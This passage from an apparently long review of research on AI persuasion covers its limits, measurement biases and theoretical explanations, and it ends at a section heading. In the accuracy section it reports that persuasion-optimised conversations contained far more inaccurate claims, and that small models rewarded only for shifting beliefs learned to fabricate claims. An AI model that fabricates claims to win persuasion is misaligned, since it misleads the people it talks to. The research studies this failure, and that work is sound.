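*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods in real advertising at Meta. The researchers trained a small model on past advertising experiments to rank short marketing texts. A language model wrote five variants of a human-written text, received the ranking model's ordering of them, and wrote five more. After human reviewers checked the leading candidates, the researchers tested 40 AI-written and 10 human-written texts on real users, gradually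 showing the more successful texts to more people.

The best AI text got 45.1% more engagement, such as clicks or opened messages, than the best human one. In two further experiments, the lead was 46.7% and 36.2%. But the text that the ranking model ranked first came 43rd out of 50 when tested, so relying on the prediction alone would have meant publishing one of the worst texts in the set.

The six best texts all came from the AI, but with 40 AI texts and only 10 human ones, this would happen by chance about 24% of the time if the two groups were equally good. The ranking model's top 30 included five of those six, but a random choice of 30 would do at least as well about one time in five. All 40 AI texts were written with the ranking model's help, so the experiment can't show how much that help contributed. It does show that writing many versions and testing them can help. It's uncertain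 whether this would work as well for changing opinions, because people can click on an advertisement without changing their minds.

### The cost in accuracy

Several of the changes that made conversations more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in their 2025 study using a version of GPT-4o with web search, whose ratings closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under the information instruction. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

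The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, instruction, training and personalisation. The 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. The AI made 22.1 claims in each of these conversations, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

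The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, having more inaccurate ones didn't predict a larger effect. Telling one Llama model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If each conversation contains ten claims, that is one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations.

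In the contest with human experts, inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). A persuader who runs out of true facts can apparently use false ones without becoming less persuasive or raising more suspicion.

Training can push a model towards fabricating claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small models that learned by trial and error and were rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief. The listeners seem to have been simulated, so the results may not carry over to people. Against stubborn listeners, the models fabricated about one claim per exchange at first and more than six after 100 rounds of training. Against neutral listeners, they used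 false information less often.

A paragraph has less room for this kind of padding, and a writer can probably find the ten or so true claims needed to fill one about most policies. But a writer who can't add more claims has a stronger reason to make each one more striking, and an invented statistic can be as striking as the writer likes. This may be why Anthropic's deceptive instruction produced the most persuasive static arguments, while fabrication didn't help in conversation. Researchers could test this by giving every reader a ten-claim paragraph and varying only how many claims are true, as long as they corrected the false ones afterwards.

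## Could the apparent ceiling come from how persuasion is measured?

All the effects reported so far are differences between average answers on a rating scale, given by people who agreed to take a survey. The scale, the averaging or the survey could distort the evidence for a ceiling.

### Running out of scale

If three readers start at 20, 60 and 95 on a 0–100 scale, their scores can rise by at most 80, 40 and 5 points. The table shows what researchers would measure if a text pushed all three equally hard, with scores capped at 100.

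| Push (points) | Starts at 20 | Starts at 60 | Starts at 95 | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 9.7 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 5 | 17.7 |
| 48 | 48 | 40 | 5 | 31.0 |

The push doubles from row to row, but the measured average grows more slowly and can't exceed 41.7 points for these three readers, however persuasive the text is. So the scale creates a ceiling, but it is far above the 6 to 12 points at issue here.

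Readers who start at 100 shrink every measured effect by the same proportion. If one reader in ten starts there, the measured effect is 10% too small, whether the true effect is 6 points or 12. Only readers who start below 100 and reach it before moving the full amount make the curve flatten.

In the 24-model experiment, the logarithmic curve predicts that a tenfold increase in model size adds 2.9 points, while the curve that levels off predicts less than 1. Suppose the larger model moves readers by 12.9 points instead of 10. About two-thirds of readers would have to start at 90 or above for the scale's 100-point limit to reduce the measured gain to 1 point. If the rest were spread evenly below 90, average agreement before reading would be about 75 or more.

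Hackenburg and colleagues chose their issues to avoid this. All ten came from earlier research by Tappin and colleagues, which had found that both Democrats and Republicans held fairly moderate views on them, on average. For the first ten issues in their 2025 study of conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues used polls to find policies with moderate public support, but they describe no such screening for the other 697. Both studies also averaged answers to several questions about each policy, so a participant could reach 100 only by giving the maximum answer to every question.

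A group with a moderate average can still include people with extreme views, since an average of 50 could come from half the group at 0 and half at 100. Averaging each party separately makes this less likely, because on many issues the people at the two extremes belong to different parties. However, the researchers also looked for issues on which messages had already measurably persuaded people, so their average effect is probably higher than it would be for policies in general.

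### Effects by starting opinion

The 24-model experiment didn't record opinions beforehand, but the conversation studies did. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found much larger effects among people who initially disagreed:

| | Everyone (points) | Initial opponents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average condition | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| Estimated most persuasive combination | 15.9 | 26.1 |

The preprint gave the last figure as 26.5 rather than the published 26.1. Both versions put it 74.3% above the average condition, which fits 26.5 better, but the difference is too small to matter here.

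The strongest estimate, 15.9 points, comes from 500 conversations. The researchers chose these with a machine-learning model that predicted the effect of each mix of AI model, instruction, training and personalisation. Each prediction came from a version of the model fitted to other data, so a lucky result in a conversation couldn't affect whether it was chosen. The figure is therefore a fair estimate for the best combinations they tried, but not an upper limit on how persuasive AI can be.

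These figures also allow a rough check for a scale limit. If supporters were reaching the top of the scale as the AI became more persuasive, the overall effect should have shrunk relative to the effect on opponents. It was 62% of the effect on opponents in the average condition and 61% in the strongest, so it barely did. The second percentage comes from only 500 conversations and could be off by several points, but there is no sign that the scale severely limited the measured effect.

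In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest with human experts, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who initially agreed less. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of prior agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. The researchers say this may partly be because people who already agreed had less room to change.

The end of the scale probably isn't the whole reason. If the 75th percentile were a rating of 75 (an invented figure), a typical AI effect of about 14 points would move someone there to 89, still 11 points below the maximum. But someone at 75 also has less left to be persuaded of than someone who starts lower, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Researchers could try to separate them by also asking about a stronger version of each policy. Someone who rates a modest carbon tax at 95 might rate a steep one at 50, and a persuasive text could still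 move the second rating.

The static messages that Bai and colleagues tested in 2022 had larger effects on people who already supported the policy, so opponents do not always shift their views more than supporters do.

### Everyone by six, or one in ten by sixty

An average shift of 6 points could mean that every reader moved by 6 points. It could also mean that 10% moved by 60 points and the rest didn't move, or that 60% moved up by 20 while 40% moved down by 15.

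A plateau would mean something different in each case. If everyone moves by 6 points, a better text has to move the same people further. If one in ten moves by 60 points, a better text has to persuade more people, and a plateau might mean that most of the persuadable ones have already been persuaded.

Before-and-after ratings could help to tell these cases apart. Suppose people's answers drift between the two ratings even after a neutral chat, with a standard deviation of 15 points (another invented figure). If persuasion adds 6 points to everyone, the changes still have a standard deviation of 15. If it adds 60 points to a random tenth, the spread grows:

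standard deviation of the effects = 60 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 18 points

standard deviation of all changes = √(15² + 18²) ≈ 23 points

An increase from 15 to 23 would be easy to detect in samples of this size. It would be harder to detect with only one rating per person, as in the 24-model experiment. Anyone who jumps by 60 points must have started at 40 or below, so the jump may move them from one side of the group to the other and leave the overall spread much the same.

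The main results in these studies are group averages, but some of the 2026 results give a little more information about individuals. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different kinds of human persuader. This measure counts people who cross the middle of the scale, so it doesn't depend on the top. The 48% could reflect a similar shift in all opponents rather than dramatic conversions among a minority. If opponents had started evenly spread between 0 and 50, moving each of them 24 points would have carried 48% across the middle, and the strongest combination in the 2025 study moved opponents by about 26 points.

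In the donation experiment, the average can be split into the share of people who gave and the amount they gave. Compared with professional canvassers, the AI increased the share by 6.0 percentage points and the average gift among donors by 12.9 pence out of a possible £1. The AI seems to have both persuaded more people to give and obtained larger gifts, although the difference in gift size may partly reflect the AI and the canvassers attracting different kinds of donors.

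Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation had a small benefit. Personalisation can work only if different people respond to different messages, so they take this result as support for theories in which people respond in similar ways. This is reasonable, but the evidence about individuals is indirect and concerns only which message suits which person. If one reader in ten were open to any competent argument and the rest to none, personalisation would achieve nothing, even though readers differed greatly in how persuadable they were.

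Averages could also hide an exceptional persuader, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human in their first two studies, 318 estimates in all. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. Their method pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average, which could hide someone exceptional, so they repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly higher than the AI's, but chance would produce about 16 if humans and AI were equally persuasive.

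### Biases that raise every result

Surveys probably make persuasion look stronger than it is elsewhere, but this doesn't necessarily weaken the evidence for a ceiling. The next table shows invented effects for three model sizes.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect outside a survey | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| If the survey doubles every effect | 3.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| If the survey adds 2 points to every effect | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

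In every row, the step from medium to large adds a third as much as the step from small to medium. The curve's height differs between rows, but it flattens in the same place. A bias that affects all texts alike also wouldn't give a maximum to a curve that had none. Bias can create a false ceiling only if it affects strong texts differently from weak ones.

The effect of the choice of participants is probably close to uniform in this sense. Hackenburg and colleagues argue this about the skewed sample in their 24-model experiment. In the 2025 study, they reweighted their volunteers to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed. They also cite earlier research where effects among online survey workers correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. But reweighting can't correct for willingness to take part, and the 2026 paper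 acknowledges that people who would refuse such conversations may respond differently.

The control group matters even less to the shape of the curve. The control group in the 24-model experiment read nothing, so the measured effect includes anything that reading 200 words about a policy does, such as prompting people to think about it. If this adds a point, it adds about a point for every competent model. Comparisons between two kinds of persuasion don't need a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the 2.94-point gap between conversation and GPT-4o's static message directly. The 2025 article gives the static message's effect as 6.1 points, while its reported 41% gain from conversation implies 7.2, but the gap doesn't depend on which figure is right.

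Dropout could also bias the results. Hackenburg and colleagues lost only 188 participants, or 0.52%, after assigning them to groups in the 24-model experiment. Even if none of them would have changed their minds, including them would lower a 5.77-point effect by only about 0.03 points. Dropout was higher in the 2026 contest, at 3.5% to 5.0%, and in the first two studies it differed between groups. The AI was still more persuasive when the researchers assumed the worst distortion this difference could have caused.

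The 24-model experiment paid people to take part and excluded those who failed an attention check. If half of a text's audience elsewhere would skip it, a 6-point effect among attentive readers becomes a 3-point effect across the whole audience. If people skipped every text equally often, this would shrink every model's effect by the same proportion. But a better writer might also persuade more people to keep reading, and an experiment that pays for attention can't measure that advantage. The measured effect could therefore level off even if better models continued to gain readers. Participants in the 2025 study talked for longer than their fixed fee required, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sustain such demanding conversations outside a survey.

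### Telling researchers what they want to hear

Participants may guess what an experiment is about and give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. This is the bias most likely to produce a curve like the one in the 24-model experiment. Readers can guess the wanted answer more easily from a clear message than from a garbled one, but brilliant writing doesn't make it any more obvious. If demand effects were the main cause of the measured persuasion, it would rise until models could write a competent paragraph and then level off.

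There is good reason to doubt that politeness matters this much. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants. Telling people the hypothesis didn't change the treatment effects. People who don't adjust their answers when told a study's purpose are unlikely to do so after guessing it.

Hackenburg and colleagues add that politeness or careless answers can't easily explain effects that last for months. In their follow-up, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained after five to ten months. This shows that some of the change was real, but it is weaker evidence about the other 11 points, because an effect would fade whether people forgot what had persuaded them or had only answered politely at first.

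Actions are harder to fake than opinions because they take effort or money. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, AI conversations had sizeable effects on political behaviour, so people aren't just changing their survey answers to be agreeable. But the conversations that change attitudes most don't necessarily change behaviour most, so a plateau on an opinion scale wouldn't show that actions had plateaued too.

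### Could the models have held back?

A company might train its models to be less persuasive as a safety measure. This could have flattened the top of the curve in the 24-model experiment, where OpenAI and Anthropic had done the post-training for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus themselves.

Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that a company would weaken its models' ability to persuade, because that skill is so close to creative writing. They think a company would more plausibly train its models to refuse political requests, and neither model refused any. This answers the worry about refusals well, but a model can comply with a request and still write rather blandly.

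The later study of conversation shows that a developer's post-training can change how persuasive a model is, which makes the worry harder to dismiss. The table compares four commercial models.

| Model | Effect in conversation (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 |

The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although the researchers believe both are considerably larger than GPT-4o. Among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, a tenfold increase in training compute added 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25), significantly more than the 0.32 points it added among models with their developers' own post-training. Differences in training may therefore have hidden the effect of scale among the commercial models, making it look as if scale had stopped helping.

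The same could have happened at the top of the static-message curve, but the error could also be in the opposite direction. If developer training made GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus more persuasive, the true returns to model size are even smaller than the experiment's estimate.

Testing static messages from the open model Llama-3.1-405B could help settle this. It has more parameters than the researchers assumed for either commercial model, and they have already post-trained it for conversation. If they trained it on the same instruction data as the 22 open models, the test would extend the curve from 72 billion to 405 billion parameters without relying on any company's post-training.

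Until someone does this, the evidence that the curve flattens at the top is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns below it. The 22 open models had the same post-training and were tested on the same issues, with the same scale and kind of participant, so a uniform bias can't explain why each additional billion parameters adds less than the one before. The advantage of conversation over a static message is also fairly certain, because both groups answered the same questions in the same survey. The proposed ceiling of 12 points is much less certain, because if paying participants for their attention doubles every effect, the ceiling outside a survey would be 6 points.

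## Why might a reader's response to one paragraph be bounded?

If the flattening is real, and not caused by the rating scale or the sample, it needs another explanation. Information theory, economics, political science and psychology each offer a possible explanation. Some imply that persuasion has a maximum, while others imply only that each improvement to a text adds less than the one before.

### How much 200 words can carry

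A short text might be too small to hold enough information to change somebody's mind. Information theory provides a way to check this by measuring information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated how many bits of information English text carries in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time. In one passage, the first guess was right for 79 of the 102 characters. A character that a reader can predict carries little information, so Shannon could use the number of guesses to calculate upper and lower bounds. When the guesser had seen the preceding 100 or so characters, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996)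 reports that researchers in 1978 used a gambling method on the same text and got an upper bound of 1.25, close to Shannon's 1.3.

Shannon took the average English word to have 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space after it:

200 words × 5.5 = 1,100 characters

1,100 × 0.6 = 660 bits, and 1,100 × 1.3 = 1,430 bits

A 200-word message therefore carries roughly a thousand bits. A reader who thinks a claim has a 40% chance of being true needs far fewer to settle the matter:

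−0.4 × log₂(0.4) − 0.6 × log₂(0.6) ≈ 0.97 bits

Most of the thousand bits encode wording, and two paragraphs that make the same case can differ in hundreds of them. A thousand bits is therefore a generous upper limit on what a reader could learn about the claim. This limit is a thousand times higher than necessary, so it can't explain why effects level off at 6 or 12 points. The number of separate claims that fit in the text, perhaps ten in 200 words, is a much tighter constraint.

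### What an argument is worth as evidence

A text can carry plenty of information and still be poor evidence. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A reader who starts with a 40% belief in the claim has odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. Evidence with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 1.33, raising the reader's belief to 57%.

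When the evidence is someone's argument, the ratio depends on what the reader thinks of the writer. Suppose her starting belief in a claim is 40%, and she thinks this writer would find such a good argument 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% if it were false. The ratio is 1.5, and her belief rises only to 50%. In the table, only the 60% figure changes.

| Chance of finding such an argument for a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief after reading |
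|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 86% |
| 45% | 2 | 57% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 44% |
| 90% | 1 | 40% |

In the last row, the writer can argue either side equally well, so the existence of a good argument for one side is no evidence for that side. Strong language models are close to this case, since they will write a decent paragraph for whichever side a researcher assigns. A reader who understood this would give less weight to a polished argument as models improved.

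Facts are harder to dismiss than rhetoric, but they are much weaker evidence when the writer selects them. Suppose ten studies have tested a policy, and each has a 70% chance of a favourable result if the policy works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. One favourable study, picked at random, should raise a reader's belief that the policy works from 40% to 61%. If the writer searched all ten for a favourable one, the reader learns only that at least one exists. That is nearly certain if the policy works and 97% likely if it doesn't, so her belief should rise only to 41%.

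A writer who can cite five favourable studies out of the ten has a much stronger case. That many would turn up 95% of the time if the policy works and 15% of the time if it doesn't, so the reader should become 81% confident that it works. This is one reason additional facts might persuade even a wary reader. It also suggests a limit for short texts, because ten supporting facts are weak evidence if the reader thinks the writer had a thousand to choose from.

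### Persuading someone who knows what you are doing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can't change the belief of a fully rational person on average, if she knows that the persuader has an interest in the outcome. The average of the beliefs she could hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, equals the belief she started with. Some results may raise her belief, but others must then lower it. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

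Decisions are different, as their example of a prosecutor and a judge illustrates. Both think there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the full outcome honestly. Without an investigation, the judge never convicts. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

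| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60 defendants even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way. Her average belief in guilt is still 30%, because it is 50% in 60 cases and zero in the other 40.

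No investigation could lead to convictions in more than 60% of cases. Each conviction requires a belief in guilt of at least 50%, so if a share q of cases end in conviction, the average belief must be at least 0.5 × q. The average is fixed at 30%, so q can't exceed 60%. This is a true ceiling, but it limits decisions rather than beliefs.

If survey ratings were beliefs of this kind, and readers were as rational as the judge, no paragraph would be expected to raise the average rating, however well the model wrote it. But readers' ratings do move by several points, so some part of the theory doesn't apply to them.

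The prosecutor's duty to report honestly doesn't explain the shift. A propagandist can leave things out, but a reader who knows about the omissions can allow for them, as with the ten studies.

The facts may also favour the persuader more than readers expected. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* studies persuasion between people who start with different beliefs. If a test of some claim gives the right answer 90% of the time, a reader who starts out 40% sure of the claim would rise to 86% after a favourable result and fall to 7% after an unfavourable one. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, these average 40%. A writer who is 80% sure of the claim thinks a favourable result is more likely than she does, and so expects her to end up at 65% on average. If the writer's estimate is the better one, readers like her will tend to move towards the writer's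 view without making any mistake.

The most likely explanation is that readers don't adjust for how the text was produced. Kamenica (2019), in a review of this field, limits the theory to people who "understand how information is generated". Participants in a persuasion survey often lack that understanding. Almost all of Bai and colleagues' readers thought a person had written the AI's message, and they may have taken it for someone's honest opinion. The quiz experiment described earlier also suggests that people are too trusting. Claude's bad advice lowered listeners' accuracy on average, which wouldn't have happened if they had known that their adviser was as likely to push a wrong answer as a right one and had adjusted for it.

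An experiment could test this explanation for static messages. Everyone would read the same paragraph, but half would first learn that a coin toss had decided which side the writer took. If readers usually take an argument as a sign that the writer believes it, the paragraph's effect should be much smaller in that half. With the standard deviation of 30 points assumed earlier, about 3,500 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point drop in the effect.

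One weakness of Bayes' rule as an explanation is that it fits almost anything. Bullock (2007) shows that it can accommodate more of ordinary political thinking than many suppose, and argues that this makes it a poor standard of rationality. The rule alone also can't predict how far a text will move a reader. If ratings were probabilities, a paragraph that moved a reader from 50 to 56 would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, and the sentence about Canberra that moved a reader from 80 to 5 would have one of about 1/76. But these ratios are calculated from the ratings after the reader has responded.

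### Taking a text in and accepting it

A superb argument does nothing for a reader who skips it or can't follow it. Psychologists built this into their models of persuasion decades ago, largely under the influence of William McGuire. According to Chaiken (1980), much of the research that followed assumed that the source, the message and the audience affect opinions only through two steps. One is reception, which means paying attention and understanding. The other is yielding, or accepting what the message argues. The two multiply:

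chance of a change = chance of reception × chance of acceptance after reception

If 60% of readers take in a text and 20% of those accept it, 12% change their minds. If a clearer version gets every reader to take it in, that rises to 20%, and further clarity adds nothing. The 24-model experiment looks very similar, since the weakest models wrote garbled or off-topic messages and most of the gain came from fixing that. Participants in a paid survey are more attentive than most audiences, so nearly all of them may already take in any competent paragraph.

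McGuire later divided the process more finely. The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in development communication, describes his list of twelve steps, which runs from exposure and attention through understanding, yielding and memory to action. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time:

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

Only 28% of people complete every step, and perfecting any single step would raise that figure to just 31%. Greatly improving one aspect of a text, such as its clarity, might therefore persuade few additional people.

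The political scientist John Zaller developed the two-step idea into what he called the Receive-Accept-Sample model. As Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, explain it, people who follow politics closely receive more messages. But they are also better at noticing when a message conflicts with their values, so they reject more of the uncongenial ones. These opposing tendencies can make the moderately attentive the easiest to persuade, as in this invented example of an uncongenial message:

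| Attention to politics | Receive it | Accept it after receiving it | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| High | 65% | 15% | 10% |

Dobrzynska and Blais tested the model using interviews with 3,609 voters during the 47-day campaign for the Canadian election of 1988, which was fought largely over free trade with the United States. The results supported the reception step, as 65% of the most politically aware third knew where the parties stood on closer ties with the US, compared with 30% of the least aware third. They did not support the acceptance step, because aware voters who had received the messages were no more likely than others to bring their opinion into line with their values.

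One election can't refute a general model, and knowing where a party stands doesn't mean a voter has taken in its arguments. Still, Dobrzynska and Blais report that a study of thirteen other cases reached broadly similar conclusions. They also object that the model's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is. Since neither term is precisely defined, a defender of the model can adjust both after seeing the results.

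### Averaging what comes to mind

The "Sample" part of Zaller's model describes how people answer survey questions. According to *Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the model's axioms, people average the considerations that come to mind most easily at that moment. Recent thoughts come to mind more easily, so a paragraph they have just read has an advantage.

This averaging produces diminishing returns. Suppose two readers both rate a policy at 50. One has ten considerations in mind and the other has 40, and half of each reader's considerations favour the policy. The table shows their new ratings after they accept more points in its favour.

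| New points accepted | Rating with 10 considerations | Rating with 40 considerations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 51.2 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 66.7 |

The first reader gains 4.5 points from the first new consideration but only about 0.8 on average from each of the last ten. The second reader knows more about the subject, and their opinion changes much less, which could explain why messages about famous candidates have so little effect. Under the model, a long conversation should also persuade more than a paragraph if it contains more points that people accept.

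In this example, a typical 6-point effect means that the reader with ten considerations accepted one or two of the message's arguments. A 200-word message has room for about ten. If the model is roughly right, readers reject, ignore or have already thought of most of the arguments in a paragraph. The figures are invented, but they suggest that the main limit is how many arguments readers accept rather than how many fit.

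Zaller later argued, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), that the core of his model is sound but that his original book overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. Some attitudes, such as fear of communism or hatred of taxes, are much harder for leaders to shape. He also cites Gabriel Lenz's finding that people who adopt their leaders' position on an issue then give it little weight when they choose whom to support. An effect on a survey answer may therefore be weak evidence of a change in a deeper opinion.

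### Arguing back

Readers can also resist a text they understand. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews evidence that people check messages against what they already believe, and trust a source more when it seems competent and well-meaning. Mercier calls this epistemic vigilance. In a later book, he argues that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail.

Vigilance could produce a true maximum, because a bolder claim moves people further if they believe it but fewer people will. Here is an invented example:

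| Claim | Gain among believers (points) | Readers who believe it | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Striking | 20 | 35% | 7.0 |
| Extraordinary | 40 | 12% | 4.8 |

On these figures, the striking claim has the largest effect, and making it bolder would reduce that effect. However, people can check a claim only against what they know, so vigilance apparently offers little protection against a plausible but invented statistic about an unfamiliar policy. In the conversations with UK participants described earlier, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

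Appeals to authority may be an exception. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) scored each persuader's messages for logic, emotion and authority. More use of authority was associated with less persuasion, both among their own 32 participants and in 750 debates from an earlier study. They didn't assign the styles at random, so a model may have appealed to authority more when its other arguments were failing.

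Psychologists have paid particular attention to counterarguing, which means thinking of objections while reading or listening. Argyle and colleagues summarise theories that people do this to protect strong opinions, and that it can weaken, cancel or even reverse a message's effect. Their motivational interview partly tested this by giving people less to argue against. If counterarguing were the main limit on persuasion, the interview should have worked best, but it was often the weakest approach. The test isn't decisive, because the ban on new arguments may have reduced the interview's effect more than its gentler manner increased it.

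Zaller accepts that engaged people can counterargue, but doubts that they often do so in politics. Among the best-informed quarter of voters in a 2008 survey, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. The two questions have no obvious logical connection. He suspects that people absorb both answers from leaders they trust, though he grants that informed people might have reached them independently.

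People may argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people told the researchers that an AI has no real opinions, or that its position is fixed in advance, so they presumably saw little point in trying to persuade it.

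The evidence account predicts nearly the opposite. If an AI's position is fixed in advance, its arguments are weak evidence, so people should discount them. Instead, people seem to have become less wary.

Other results on labels are mixed. The magazine Reason reports a debate experiment in which participants who believed their opponent was an AI also moved further towards its position. But the experiment did not assign those beliefs at random, and people may have preferred to think that a machine had persuaded them. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment with 955 people in which labelling the persuader as an AI or a human expert made no difference. Beliefs about conspiracies depend more on factual claims than beliefs about the best time to exercise do, so the facts may have mattered more in that experiment than any wish to win the argument.

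It's uncertain how much of this applies to static messages. Readers can't persuade the writer of a paragraph, whether it's a person or a machine, so the motive that Tomaino describes should be weak from the start. Readers can still think of objections, and a static text can't be changed to address them as it could in a conversation. If unanswered objections limit how persuasive static messages are, a paragraph that addresses the most common ones in advance should persuade more than one of the same length that ignores them.

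### Small steps in the same direction

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock argues from a series of randomised trials that nearly everybody moves at least a little in the direction of the information they receive, and that backlash is rare or non-existent. Different kinds of people also move by similar amounts, which is the "parallel" of the title. If he is right, a small average effect isn't the result of supporters moving towards a message while opponents move away from it, and removing backlash wouldn't make the effect much larger.

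Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern. Suppose a paragraph has a likelihood ratio of 1.27 for everyone. A group that starts at 30% would rise to 35.2%, and one that starts at 70% would rise to 74.8%. Both gain about 5 points, so they disagree almost as much as before. Lasting disagreement between groups therefore doesn't show that either group ignored the evidence.

Argyle and colleagues summarise this research as showing that information persuades people as long as it doesn't come with strong signals about which group the sender belongs to. The AI messages in most of these experiments carry no party label, so they have probably avoided one source of resistance that a campaign leaflet would face.

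Individuals can move by different amounts even when group averages are similar. Moore and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement after each message in a conversation with GPT-5. They then used an algorithm to sort 84 of these records into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster moved by about 4 points on average, and the 40 in the other by about 44. The second cluster moved a lot early on, then drifted partly back.

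The division into two clusters would suggest that about half of people resist almost completely, but a clustering algorithm will separate large movers from small ones even when most people lie somewhere in between. The model also argued against whichever side each person started on, so someone whose first rating was extreme by chance would tend to drift back towards the middle and look persuaded. The early movement is more relevant to static messages, because it suggests that the opening message may produce much of the persuasive effect of a whole conversation.

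### A maximum, or only less each time?

| Explanation | Does it imply a maximum? | What could raise the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the text | Yes, but far above any effect observed | Nothing needs to, as there is room to spare |
| Readers who discount chosen evidence | Yes, set by their trust in the writer | A more trusted source, or evidence the writer couldn't have picked |
| Reception | Yes, once everyone takes the text in | More attention, where readers aren't paid to give it |
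| Averaging of considerations | No, only diminishing returns up to the end of the scale | More points that readers accept, or a less familiar subject |
| Vigilance | Yes, if bolder claims lose believers faster than they gain force | Claims that fit what readers already believe |
| Parallel updating | No, it describes a pattern and doesn't set its size | – |

Two of these explanations together can produce something like the curve in the 24-model experiment. Reception improves quickly as models learn to write clearly and on topic, until it can improve no further. After that, better models can gain only by offering points that readers accept, and each of those points adds less than the last. In data that stop at 300 billion parameters, the result would look a lot like a plateau, although the effect would still be rising slowly.

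A hard maximum is harder to explain than diminishing returns, which follow from fairly ordinary assumptions about how people read and answer questions. A reader would have a maximum, perhaps a very low one, if she discounted every argument because it had been chosen to persuade her. But most of the evidence suggests that readers aren't that careful. Their views shift towards a text's position even when its writer would have argued the other side just as readily, false claims seem to work about as well as true ones, and knowing that a persuader is an AI doesn't reliably make readers more skeptical. A fixed limit near 12 points would require readers to be warier than these experiments have found.

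## Does the effect last, and do many short messages add up?

Even if no single paragraph can move readers by more than 12 points, a campaign can send another one next week or show the same one to ten times as many people. Sending more messages can move the same readers by more than 12 points only if some of each effect lasts until the next message arrives and that message adds to it.

### How quickly opinions drift back

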